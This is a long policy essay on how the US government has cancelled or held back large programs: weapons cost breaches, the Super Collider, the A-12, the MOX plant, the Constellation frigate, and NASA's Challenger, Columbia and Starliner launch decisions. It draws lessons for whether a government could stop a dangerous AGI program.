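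GAO also objects to programs that begin development before their technology is ready. It generally counts a technology as mature only when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs on the Pentagon's fast-track route, which should take no more than five years, started with technologies below that standard. The F-15EX fighter started with mature ones and reached full production in time. But it was a new version of an existing plane, so it may be a poor guide to what an entirely new weapon could achieve.

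By this measure Sentinel is not ready either. Only four of its 15 critical technologies are mature, and the program has written about 18 percent of its software. Officials plan to demonstrate most of the remaining technologies in flight tests and full system tests after the new Milestone B. If the Pentagon grants that approval in December 2026, it will again start full development with most of the technology unproven. But it will know far more about the silos than it did in 2020, and the silos and other ground facilities were the main reason the first estimate was too low.

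### The case for certification

A high rate of certification does not show that the certifications were wrong. If a weapon is worth more than it will cost to finish, canceling it because of an old estimate would waste money, and the law rightly lets the secretary certify it. The Pentagon would certify most programs if it started only weapons it badly needed, but also if it approved everything, so the number of cancellations is not enough to tell which is true.

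Repeated breaches are somewhat better evidence. The secretary must certify that managers can control a program's cost, and a later breach suggests that they could not. The F-35 fighter had breached three times by 2009. The evidence is still imperfect, because the 2006 change in the law made some old cost growth count as a new breach.

McCurdy wanted the law to inform Congress, and by that standard it has worked quite well. Without it, the public might have learned much later that Sentinel's cost had grown by 81 percent. Congress used the information, attaching conditions to the program in its defense act for 2025 and writing the 450 silos into law a year later. It knew the price and chose to keep the missile, although critics think it chose badly.

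Programs that never have a breach may also control their costs better because of the threat of one. Breaches fell from about 5.7 a year between 1997 and 2009 to 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012. Tighter budgets, fewer new programs and better cost estimates could all explain this, and the Congressional Research Service noted that few analysts credited the law. Some managers have learned to stay under the limit. A Marine Corps program reportedly cut a planned purchase of attack helicopters from 105 to 58 to avoid a critical breach.

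The law also doesn't cover a growing share of spending, because fast-track programs are exempt however much they cost. In 2026 GAO reviewed 23 of the largest, worth at least $49 billion together, and seven of them had joined the fast track in the past year. Highly classified programs are exempt too, and a government AGI program could easily be one of them.

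## Federal programs that were cancelled

The Nunn-McCurdy law has ended few weapons programs, but the US government has cancelled other large projects after spending a billion dollars or more on them. It cancelled a Navy bomber in 1991, a particle accelerator in 1993, a nuclear fuel plant in 2018 and most of a class of frigates in 2025. These cases are evidence about what made cancellation possible, but not about how often governments stop failing programs, because the list includes only cancellations.

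### How support hardens as contracts spread

The economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll argued that politics makes programs hard to stop once they are under way. Before a program starts, its jobs don't exist yet, and few people will fight for them. Once an agency signs contracts, firms and workers in particular districts have something to lose, and their representatives have a reason to keep the program regardless of what it is likely to achieve. An article in The American Prospect drew on their work to argue that Congress should settle a program's rules before spending any money on it.

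Cohen and Noll (1983), in *The Political Economy of Government Programs to Promote New Technology*, predicted that once a project was under way, officials would rush the research to reach the demonstration stage, continue after learning that the payoff was not worth the cost, and redefine the program's goals. Cohen, Noll and colleagues (1991), in *The Technology Pork Barrel*, examined six programs, including the space shuttle and synthetic fuels. Cohen told the journalist Anne Michaud, in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, that only communications satellites had been worth their cost.

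Their main example was the Clinch River reactor in Tennessee, which was meant to demonstrate a "breeder", a reactor that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. The case for it assumed that electricity demand would grow quickly, uranium was scarce and the nuclear industry would keep booming. Cohen said that none of this was true by 1975, but the government kept trying to build the reactor for another eight years, with subcontractors all over the country. As its cost grew, officials cut the smaller research projects that might have been useful later.

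President Jimmy Carter tried to end the Clinch River project starting in 1977, but Congress refused. In 1981 an amendment to stop it failed in the House by 186 votes to 206. By then the expected cost had risen from $700 million to $3.2 billion, and the government had spent more than $1 billion without starting construction, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1981 Scorecard Vote* (1981). Congress ended the project in 1983.

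Local jobs protect mid-sized projects the most, according to the article in The American Prospect. Legislators have little to gain from a small project, and a very large one attracts so much attention that party and ideology matter more than jobs. An AGI program would surely be very large, so its survival might depend less on where its data centers were than on how voters felt about the race to build AGI.

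### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Super Collider was a very large federal project that was cancelled. Physicists planned to send protons in opposite directions around a 54-mile underground ring in Texas and study the collisions. The Reagan administration backed it to restore American leadership in particle physics.

In 1987 the Department of Energy told Congress that the Superconducting Super Collider would cost $5.3 billion and open in 1996. By January 1991 the estimate was $8.25 billion and the opening date was 1999. Rezendes, testifying for GAO in 1993, put the cost above $11 billion (*Federal Research*). To the department's estimate he added $1.2 billion for items it had left out, such as the detectors, and at least $1.6 billion for a further three-year delay.

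The delay came from limiting annual spending to save money. The collider's laboratory had calculated that a federal limit of $650 million a year would add 18 months and $570 million to the project. Under a limit of $550 million, the project would never finish, because overheads and inflation would eventually absorb most of the money. A funder unwilling either to stop a project or to fund it adequately can therefore keep spending on something that is never completed.

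The department had also threatened to cancel the collider without following through. In 1989 a senior official said the government would build it for $5.9 billion "or we are not going to build it at all", according to *Looking Back* (1993), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. The estimate passed that figure within two years, but work continued.

Congress was enthusiastic about the collider at first. The House voted 331 to 92 to proceed in 1989 (Riordan, *A bridge too far*, 2016). In June 1992 it voted 232 to 181 to end the project, but the Senate voted 62 to 32 to keep it (Voteview, *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 446*, 1992). The legislators who negotiated the final bill supported the collider and gave it $517 million. The House then approved the bill by 245 to 143, which angered the collider's opponents (AIP, *House Passes SSC Funding Bill; SSC Opponents Outraged*, 1992).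 The bill also paid for energy and water projects across the country, so it is hard to tell how many members had changed their minds about the collider.

The same tactic failed the next year. The House voted 280 to 150 against the collider in June 1993, the Senate voted 57 to 42 for it in September, and the negotiators again restored the money. This time the House voted 282 to 143 to send the bill back with instructions to end the project, as AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993) reported. President Bill Clinton signed the final bill with regret at the end of October. Of the 113 first-term members who took part in the key House vote, 81 opposed the collider. Many had promised voters they would cut spending, and none had helped start the project, which probably made it easier to give up.

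By the time Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, the federal government and Texas had spent about $2 billion, less than a fifth of the expected total. Eighteen months earlier, GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) had predicted that Congress would become more likely to keep paying as the investment grew. The prediction assumed that spending money brings a project closer to completion, but after $2 billion of work the collider still needed at least $9 billion, more than the Department of Energy's 1991 estimate for the whole project.

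Foreign money might have saved the Superconducting Super Collider. The Department of Energy wanted $1.7 billion from other countries, mostly Japan, but by late 1992 it had received only about $15 million, from India, Russia and China. Riordan describes a letter drafted in early 1993 for Clinton to send to Japan's prime minister, asking for $1 billion. The National Security Council objected that Japan might conclude the United States cared more about the collider than about aid to Russia, and Clinton never sent the letter. Other governments also had little reason to pay for a project that the United States had designed to put itself ahead of them.

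The end of the Cold War weakened the case for the Superconducting Super Collider as an expensive display of American leadership, and it made the budget deficit a more urgent concern. The remaining competitor, the European physics laboratory CERN, was planning a less powerful collider in a tunnel it already had. Opponents of the American collider asked why American physicists did not join CERN's project instead. Many later did, and in 2012 CERN's collider found the Higgs boson, the particle both machines were meant to look for.

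The cost of CERN's collider also rose, by about half, from 2.8 billion to 4.3 billion Swiss francs, but the project survived with the support of more than 20 countries. This does not fit the two-bank model, in which dividing the money between funders makes a rescue harder. Riordan points out that CERN did not have to defend its collider before a legislature every year, and that its governing council usually works by consensus. The overrun was also smaller than the American one. Still, the example suggests that the European Future AI Initiative's many sponsors might find it harder to leave than the model implies.

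Jobs partly explain why Congress cancelled the collider but kept the space station. In June 1993, the House kept the station by one vote in the same week that it voted against the collider. The station had many of the same problems, but it supported more jobs in more places than the collider, which had 1,278 subcontracts.

Closing the collider was expensive too. GAO's *Federal Research* (1994) put the cost at $568 million, not counting the $539 million that Texas wanted back. The department let two subcontractors finish because stopping them would have cost more. One $3.1 million contract needed another $544,000 of work, while ending it would have cost about $632,000. But closing the whole project would cost about an eighth of what remained to be spent on it, even with Texas's full claim included.

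### The A-12 and the price that nobody could exceed

The A-12 was a stealth bomber that the Navy wanted to fly from aircraft carriers. In 1988 the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a fixed-price contract to develop it, which required them to pay any costs above a ceiling. According to Time's *The A-12*, the price was $4.8 billion and the plane contained too much unproven technology for such a contract.

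The A-12's fixed-price contract was a hard budget constraint on paper, but it gave both the contractors and the Navy a reason to hide bad news. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The A-12, Settled At Last* explains that the contractors feared a costly default if they admitted how late and expensive the plane had become. The Navy's managers feared that if they acknowledged the problems, the fixed price would no longer hold and the Navy would have to pay the extra cost. So the Navy told Defense Secretary Dick Cheney that the program was on time and on budget, and he repeated this to Congress in 1990.

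Secrecy helped conceal the A-12's problems. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down*, the program abandoned standard reporting procedures and kept out officials who worked for Cheney and for the Navy secretary. Someone in the Pentagon wrote a report on the plane's problems, but nobody passed it on. A Navy lawyer, Chester Paul Beach, later found that the contractors had seen costs and delays growing but had not told the Navy in time.

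After press reports revealed some of this, Cheney ordered an investigation. The companies needed more money, and the Defense Department refused to provide it. Cheney canceled the A-12 in January 1991, before it had flown. The companies had received at least $1.3 billion, more than a quarter of the contract price.

Cheney had vouched for the program in public, which Staw's experiments suggest would have made him more likely to keep it. The deception may have made cancelling it easier, because he could blame the people who had misled him. He also had other planes available, and the Navy went on to buy a larger version of its F/A-18 fighter, although it did not have a stealth aircraft ready for carriers until 2019. The A-12 was designed to fight the Soviet Union, which was in its last year. The war against Iraq began ten days after the cancellation, but the A-12 had never flown and could not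 have been used in it.

The lawsuit lasted 23 years. The contractors owed the government $1.3 billion if they had defaulted, but the government owed them their costs if it had ended the contract for its own convenience. The contractors argued that the Navy had acted only because Cheney told it to. Cheney had also moved so fast that he never formally asked them why he should not end the contract, which experts told the Los Angeles Times (1991) was a serious mistake. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not settle part of the dispute because the evidence about stealth technology was secret.

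In 2014 Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, and General Dynamics each agreed to provide about $200 million in goods and services, according to AIN's *20-Year Legal Battle Over Canceled A-12 Ends* (2014). The government recovered less than a third of what it had demanded, without interest, but it never had to buy the plane. A future official who wanted to end an AGI contractor's work could learn from this to follow the contract's procedures, but might not have time if the reason was an immediate danger.

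### The plutonium plant that two presidents tried to stop

In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. The United States planned to build a plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina to turn its plutonium into mixed oxide (MOX) fuel for power stations.

In 2007 the Energy Department expected the plant to cost $4.8 billion and be ready in 2016. By 2012 it had spent $3.4 billion, and the contractor wanted about $4 billion more. In 2016 the department raised the total to $17.2 billion and moved completion to 2048, an estimate that GAO considered reliable. Meanwhile, the department's analysts had found a cheaper method: mixing the plutonium with an inert material and burying it in New Mexico.

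The Obama administration first proposed suspending construction of the MOX plant in its budget of March 2014. South Carolina sued, and the administration agreed to keep building that year. The Obama and Trump administrations both later proposed cancelling the plant outright. By March 2018, the Department of Energy had requested cancellation in three consecutive budgets (Leone, 2018, *DOE Eyes Waiver to Cancel MOX Plant, Despite Doubts on Capitol Hill*). Congress kept funding construction. The plant's best-known defender was Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, and the state's politicians emphasized the jobs and the need to keep plutonium away from militants.

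The plant's supporters said it was about 70 percent complete, but GAO's *Plutonium Disposition* (2017) put the figure at 30 percent. By then the department had spent more than $5 billion, which was about 30 percent of the latest cost estimate and more than the entire 2007 estimate. Finishing in 2048 would have meant spending roughly $400 million a year for three more decades. That plan would have worked fairly well for preserving construction jobs but poorly for disposing of plutonium.

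A compromise in the defense act for 2018 ended the stalemate. It let the energy secretary stop construction by certifying that the alternative would cost less than about half as much as the rest of the MOX program, including running the plant. Secretary Rick Perry did so that May, estimating that burial would cost $19.9 billion. This implies that the department expected the rest of the MOX program to cost at least about $40 billion. The rule let legislators accept the closure without voting directly for it. The test was demanding, because an alternative that saved only a third of the money would have failed.

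Even then, a federal judge in South Carolina blocked the closure in June. An appeals court lifted the order, and the Department of Energy (2019) told Congress that it had sent the contractor a termination notice on October 10, 2018, more than four and a half years after the first attempt to suspend the work.

Two other changes made the closure easier to accept. Russia had suspended the plutonium agreement in 2016, so the United States was no longer building the plant as its part of a mutual deal. The administration also proposed using the unfinished building to make plutonium cores for nuclear warheads, which promised new work at the site. The plant never reopened as a fuel factory, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered the department to halt most of the dilution program and offer surplus plutonium to companies as reactor fuel.

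### The Constellation frigate

The Navy chose an existing European design for its Constellation-class frigate to save time. It then changed the design extensively and let the shipyard in Wisconsin start building in 2022, before the drawings were complete. The expected delivery of the first ship slipped from September 2026 to late 2029.

The Navy had planned to buy at least 20 Constellation-class frigates and had ordered six, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Constellation (FFG-62) and FF(X) Class Frigate Programs* (2026). On November 25, 2025, Navy Secretary John Phelan canceled the last four, on which the yard had not started work. According to Naval News' *Constellation-class Frigate Program Cancelled, U.S. Navy Looking for Faster Procurement of Alternatives* (2025), the yard continued with the first two, partly to keep its workers employed until the Navy had other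 ships for them to build. In August 2026 the Navy still listed both as continuing.

Phelan settled the terms with the shipbuilder in advance and ended the contract for the Navy's convenience, which should prevent a repeat of the A-12 lawsuit. This also meant the shipbuilder did not bear the cost of failure alone. A shipbuilder that expects new orders after a cancellation has less reason to fear one, so the Navy may have canceled the ship without doing much to harden the shipbuilder's budget constraint.

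This program had a strong rival in China, which already had the larger fleet and was still expanding it. Phelan cited the need to grow the American fleet faster as a reason to cancel the frigate, an argument he could make because he had another ship in mind. In December 2025 the Navy chose a smaller frigate based on a Coast Guard cutter, and it hopes to launch the new ship by 2028. It requested about $1.4 billion for the ship in its 2027 budget, according to Janes. It is uncertain whether the replacement will be any faster to build, because the Navy also chose the Constellation for its proven design.

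### Stopping for cost and stopping for danger

In all four cases, the government had not yet spent most of the planned money and had another way to get at least part of what it wanted.

| Program | Stage reached | Share of cost spent | Substitute | Rival | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-12, 1991 | Not yet flown | At least a quarter of the contract price | Improved F/A-18 | Soviet Union, near collapse | Defense secretary |
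| Super Collider, 1993 | About 15 miles of tunnels and shafts | Less than a fifth | CERN's planned collider | Friendly European laboratory | Congress, against the president's wishes |
| MOX plant, 2018 | 30 percent built, by GAO's count | About a third | Dilution and burial | None | Energy secretary, after Congress allowed it |
| Constellation, 2025 | Two ships under construction | Six of at least 20 ships ordered | Frigate based on a cutter | China, with a growing fleet | Navy secretary, with the builder's agreement |

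The frigate is the most relevant of these to the argument that a government in a race cannot stop. The program was slow, and the government cancelled it when a faster one seemed available, even though the country faced a strong rival. But a substitute is less helpful when a program is stopped because it is dangerous. If a government closed an AGI project because the system was unsafe and gave the work to another laboratory, that laboratory might well build something equally unsafe.

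All four programs were also failing by their own standards, and officials stopped them because they were late, too expensive or no longer needed. Nobody had to give up a machine that worked. An AGI program could become dangerous because its research was going well, perhaps when there was little money left to spend. These cancellations are therefore weak evidence that a government would stop an AGI program for safety.

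Clinch River comes somewhat closer to testing whether danger alone can stop a program. GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979) recorded that Carter's objections included the fear that breeder reactors would spread plutonium and help other countries build nuclear weapons. Congress kept funding the reactor anyway, and President Ronald Reagan then supported it. Congress eventually ended it, mainly because of its cost.

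The American supersonic airliner, another of Cohen and Noll's six cases, is more encouraging. Congress ended the program in 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype, even though Britain and France were already testing Concorde. Cost was a large part of the argument against it, as were sonic booms and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. Voters could judge the booms for themselves. In 1964 the government had flown supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months to see how residents would react, and thousands complained. The people most at risk from a secret AI project would probably have no such warning.

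## NASA's launch decisions on the Space Shuttle and Starliner

Before every Space Shuttle launch, NASA's managers had to certify that the vehicle was ready to fly. Refusing would delay one flight without ending the program, so these reviews are better evidence about safety gates than the cancellations above. NASA launched the shuttle 135 times. On two of those flights, in 1986 and 2003, all seven astronauts aboard each died after managers had accepted a known fault. In 2024 NASA faced a similar decision about Boeing's Starliner capsule and refused to let two astronauts return in it.

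### Challenger's readiness review

The shuttle's boosters came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. On January 28, 1986, gas escaped through a joint in Challenger's right booster, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

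The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes the flight readiness review that should have prevented this. Contractors certified their own parts in writing. Project managers at the NASA centers reviewed those certificates, and then the shuttle program manager in Houston did. About two weeks before launch, a senior official from headquarters chaired a final review. A management team met the day before launch to deal with anything new.

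The final review could consider only what lower levels had passed on to it. Since 1982 NASA had listed the O-rings as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the vehicle. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring in a nozzle joint by 0.171 inches, when Marshall had expected 0.070 inches at most. NASA then imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying because of a safety problem. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, waived it six times in a row. The constraint was very soft, since the person who could lift it was responsible for the project it would have delayed. The officials in charge of the final review did not know about the constraint.

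NASA's safety staff were in no position to object. At Marshall and at the Kennedy launch site, they generally reported to the managers whose work they checked. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety overall and had a staff of 20. The Rogers Commission found that only two of them worked on shuttle reliability and quality, one for 25 percent of the time and the other for 10 percent.

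### A refusal that lasted two hours

On the afternoon before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the pad would fall to about 22°F overnight. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and a lot of soot had blown past them. In a teleconference that began at 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F. George Hardy of NASA's Marshall center said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, so at that point Thiokol had in effect stopped the launch.

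Mulloy objected that NASA had no temperature limit for the joint, and that Thiokol was proposing a new one the night before a launch. With such a limit, he said, the shuttle might not fly until April. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, then told Lund to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Lund, Mason and two other managers decided the matter, and at about 11 p.m. the company recommended launching.

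Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. Within a few hours that evening, the burden of proof reversed. He and his colleagues were now trying to prove that the booster would fail, and they could not.

The engineers might have made a stronger case from records they already had. The discussion covered only flights with O-ring damage, and since one of those had launched at 75°F, temperature did not seem to matter much. The commission later looked at all the flights and found damage on 3 of the 20 with joints at 66°F or warmer, and on all 4 of those at 63°F or colder. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would have been about 1 in 300. This figure overstates the evidence a little, because the commission chose its dividing line after the accident.

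The reason Thiokol's managers dropped their refusal is less certain. The commission concluded that they had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer, although Mason testified that Marshall's remarks had little effect on him. NASA was considering a second booster supplier at the time. In Segal's model a second supplier disciplines the first, but here the prospect of one may have made Thiokol more eager to please NASA.

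The officials who could have overruled Marshall never heard about the argument. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, chose not to tell the program manager, and Mulloy thought that the issue belonged at his own level and that Thiokol had resolved it. Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard only that some people at Thiokol had worried about the weather and that everyone now agreed. He testified that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the flight, though he had an obvious reason to say so afterwards.

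### How damage became normal

According to the Rogers Commission, managers first failed to recognize the fault in the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. The commission put most of the blame on communication and management at the Marshall center, and that interpretation has dominated later discussion, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the center.

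The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she explains that she first looked for misconduct, which by her definition required broken rules, and studied three of the most controversial incidents in depth. She found that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules, which allowed waivers.

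Vaughan called what happened the "normalization of deviance". The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings, so the first damage, in 1981, was a clear departure from the design. Engineers calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal. Managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again and returned safely. The next time they found damage, reviewers compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Small steps could add up to a large departure without any decision that looked reckless, as they can in a weapons program that keeps resetting its baseline.

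Vaughan's account explains the years before the accident better than the night before it, when engineers did recognize a departure from experience and said so. She argued that officials above Marshall knew so little because large organizations condense information as it moves upward, and doubts drop out of the summaries. The commission's explanation implies that better managers and stricter reporting would have prevented most of the danger, while Vaughan's implies that honest people could repeat the mistake while following every procedure.

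The managers do not seem to have thought they were gambling. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA ultimately lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. Someone who believes the first estimate will approve a flight that someone who believes the second would stop, even if both value a life equally.

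### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint, created a new safety office at headquarters and resumed flights in September 1988. On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam weighing less than two pounds fell off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. It broke a hole in the wing's heat-resistant edge, and Columbia disintegrated during reentry on February 1.

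The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found a history much like that of the O-rings. NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed foam that could hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank hit a booster. Managers asked for an explanation but set a deadline that let two more shuttles launch first, and Columbia was the second.

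While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, stopped one request after she could not find anyone with a formal requirement for the pictures. The board noted that the engineers again had to prove the situation was unsafe. Ham also told colleagues that no one could do much about foam damage during the flight.

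She may have been wrong about that. At the board's request, NASA later studied whether it could have rescued the crew. Columbia's supplies could have lasted until about February 15, and technicians were already preparing another shuttle, Atlantis, for a launch in March. The study concluded that if managers had learned of the damage within the first few days of the flight, Atlantis might have reached Columbia's crew in time, at considerable risk to its own crew. Because the managers saw no alternative to landing, they had less reason to find out how bad the damage was.

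The board also examined NASA's finances, which is unusual for an accident inquiry. NASA's budget lost 13 percent of its purchasing power between 1993 and 2002, and the shuttle's budget and workforce shrank by about 40 percent. The International Space Station was almost $5 billion over budget, and the White House and Congress in effect put the station on probation until NASA showed it could finish a basic version on time. To do that, NASA had to launch a connecting module, Node 2, on the shuttle by February 19, 2004. Some managers received a screensaver that counted down to that date. A serious investigation of foam would have put the date at risk.

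Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam strike but said little. The board attributed this partly to the staff's dependence on the shuttle program for funding. It recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

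### A protected program with a tight budget

The shuttle program was very hard to cancel. After Challenger, Congress paid about $2 billion for a replacement orbiter, and after Columbia the government kept the remaining shuttles flying until 2011 to complete the International Space Station. But both accidents happened when the program was short of money, time or both, rather than when money was plentiful, which suggests that this protection was not enough by itself to soften safety gates. Before Challenger, NASA was trying to work up to 24 flights a year, had put off buying spare parts and was taking parts from one orbiter to launch another.

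Before the Columbia accident, the space station's soft budget helped to harden the shuttle's. NASA's total funding was almost flat, so much of the money for the station's overrun had to come from elsewhere in the agency, including the shuttle program. The same may be happening with Sentinel.

The deadlines were also more flexible than the managers had assumed. Mulloy worried about waiting until April 1986, but the accident stopped flights for 32 months. NASA launched Node 2 in October 2007, more than three and a half years late, and the station survived. NASA's managers hurried because they did not expect their political sponsors to forgive a delay, unlike the managers Kornai described, who overspent because they expected to be rescued. A believable promise of more time might have made it easier to investigate the foam.

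A secure budget can remove a reason to ignore a warning, but more money would not have solved everything at NASA. The agency could have spent it on extra flights. By 2003 the main obstacle to fixing the foam was that managers no longer regarded it as dangerous, and people rarely ask for money to fix something they consider normal.

### The first test of the reforms

NASA gave its engineering and safety officials a line of authority separate from the programs they reviewed. In July 2005, another large piece of foam broke off during the first shuttle launch after the Columbia accident. It missed the wing, but NASA stopped flights for almost a year.

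At the next readiness review, in June 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching because foam on another part of the tank might come off. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard the whole argument, overruled them, and took responsibility in public. The shuttle flew safely on July 4. The reforms had made the objection much more visible than Thiokol's had been in 1986, but had not given the objectors a veto over the administrator.

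Scolese and O'Connor did not fight the decision, because they thought the danger was mainly to the vehicle. If foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could stay on the space station until another shuttle came for them. Griffin also argued for accepting more risk because the shuttle was due to retire in 2010, four years later, and more delay would crowd the later flights.

### What went wrong on Starliner

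When the shuttle retired, NASA decided to buy rides to the station from companies. In 2014 it gave Boeing a fixed-price contract for $4.2 billion and SpaceX one for $2.6 billion, so that one spacecraft would be available if the other was late or grounded. SpaceX's Crew Dragon carried its first astronauts in 2020. Boeing's Starliner carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on June 5, 2024, on a test flight meant to last about ten days.

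As Starliner approached the station, five of the small thrusters that steer it failed, and for a time the crew could not fully control it or move it forward. Controllers and crew recovered four of them, and the capsule docked. Ground tests suggested that repeated firing had overheated the thrusters until a Teflon part in the valves swelled and blocked the propellant. Starliner was also leaking the helium that pushes propellant to the thrusters. SpaceQ (2026), quoting NASA's later investigation, reports that seven of the eight helium manifolds leaked, most probably because their seals reacted with the propellant's oxidizer.

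After weeks of tests, engineers still could not predict how much use Starliner's thrusters could withstand on the return flight. On August 2, Boeing publicly expressed confidence in the capsule. On August 24, NASA decided to bring it back empty, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024). NASA took two other astronauts off the next Dragon flight to make room for Wilmore and Williams, who returned in March 2025 after 286 days.

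Starliner landed safely in September 2024, but one of the crew module's thrusters failed on the way down. NASA officials said at the time that a backup had prevented any loss of performance. The investigation later found that a crew would have died if the backup had failed too, so the safe landing is not proof that NASA had been too cautious.

NASA's program manager, Steve Stich, called the argument about the return a tense technical discussion and said he would not describe it as a yelling match. But investigators heard about yelling in their 66 interviews, and one person called the meetings "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that some interviewees felt NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, instead of Boeing having to show it was safe. The burden of proof had begun to shift, as it had before both shuttle accidents,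 but this time uncertainty was enough to stop the flight.

### The earlier decisions to fly

NASA published the investigation on February 19, 2026. Before Starliner's first uncrewed flight, in 2019, NASA had known that the thrusters might get hotter than their tests had covered. That flight ended early because of a software error. Several thrusters failed on the second uncrewed flight, in 2022. NASA then accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heating problem, and the report said that this decision mischaracterized how serious the problem was. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator since December 2025, said that reviews of the earlier flights had often stopped short of the cause or accepted a fault as "an unexplained anomaly", according to Aerospace America. Vaughan's description of the O-rings would fit these thrusters well.

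The report named three root causes, all organizational. NASA's hands-off approach to the contract left it knowing too little about the capsule, Boeing's engineering was inadequate, and the program's managers wanted two successful providers so much that they accepted more risk. NASA acknowledged that this aim had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and after the flight.

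During the five years before the crewed flight, the program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date, because the date kept slipping by small amounts. Staff therefore worked for years as if launch were imminent. Isaacman blamed "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Michigan Public (2026). Repeated short delays can put more pressure on a safety review than one long delay.

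Under its fixed-price contract, Boeing has absorbed most of the extra costs, which passed $2 billion in 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). NASA could therefore refuse to return the crew on Starliner without having to ask Congress for most of the money to fix the capsule. But a company that pays for its own tests has a reason to run fewer of them, and this kind of contract gave NASA limited rights to inspect Boeing's work. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, published in June 2026, found that NASA had not even used its rights to Boeing's flight simulator data. It also concluded that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing and had accepted unrealistic schedules.

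Readers might discount Isaacman's account somewhat because he was criticizing his predecessors and had flown twice on spacecraft built by Boeing's competitor. But the investigation was complete before he took office, and the inspector general found many of the same weaknesses.

NASA took 21 months to classify the crewed Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. It had taken only months to label the uncrewed 2019 flight a high visibility close call. ClickOrlando (2026) reported that Isaacman attributed the delay partly to internal pressure to keep Boeing in the program. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut and member of NASA's safety advisory panel, said that an early classification would have made it much clearer who had authority to decide on the crew's return.

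### The second spacecraft and the reforms

NASA officials had the lessons of the shuttle in mind when they made the Starliner decision in August 2024. The agency's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, said he was focused on fighting "organizational silence" and accepted that this might slow the decision. The administrator, Bill Nelson, had flown on the last shuttle mission before Challenger, and he mentioned the Challenger and Columbia accidents when he announced the decision. Engineers from outside the program took part in the debate, and the argument reached the top of the agency, unlike the Thiokol engineers' objections to launching Challenger.

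Still, the second spacecraft probably mattered more. Suppose, using invented figures, that returning in Starliner carried a 2 percent chance of killing the crew and returning in Dragon carried a 0.5 percent chance. With Dragon available, refusing Starliner would have cut the risk by three quarters. Without Dragon, the astronauts would have had to stay on the station with no lifeboat of their own until Boeing understood the thrusters. If that wait carried a 3 percent risk, returning in Starliner would have been safer, even with the same evidence about the thrusters.

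Russia and China have made similar refusals without NASA's reforms. When a Russian Soyuz capsule lost its coolant at the station in December 2022, Russia sent up an empty one to replace it, and the crew stayed for about a year instead of six months. In November 2025 three Chinese astronauts found cracks in a window of their capsule and came home in the one that had brought their replacements. China then launched an empty capsule for the crew left behind. In both cases a spare of the same design was enough, because officials blamed a chance impact. Starliner's fault was in the design, so NASA needed a capsule from a different supplier.

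But NASA already had both Dragon and its reforms when it approved the launch in June 2024. At that point the evidence of danger came from test data and earlier flights, whereas by August the thrusters had failed publicly. Refusing to bring the crew back on Starliner also set the program back less than refusing to launch, which would have delayed the second provider that NASA had been trying to get for ten years. Stich estimated that the flight had met 85 to 90 percent of its objectives even without a crew on the way back.

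NASA could therefore refuse to use Starliner more easily because it had Dragon, but its wish to keep two suppliers made refusing harder. A government that funded two AI laboratories for safety's sake could have the same trouble refusing the weaker one if it began to fail its tests. The closest equivalent to Dragon would be an older or rival model that had already passed its safety tests and could do the same work.

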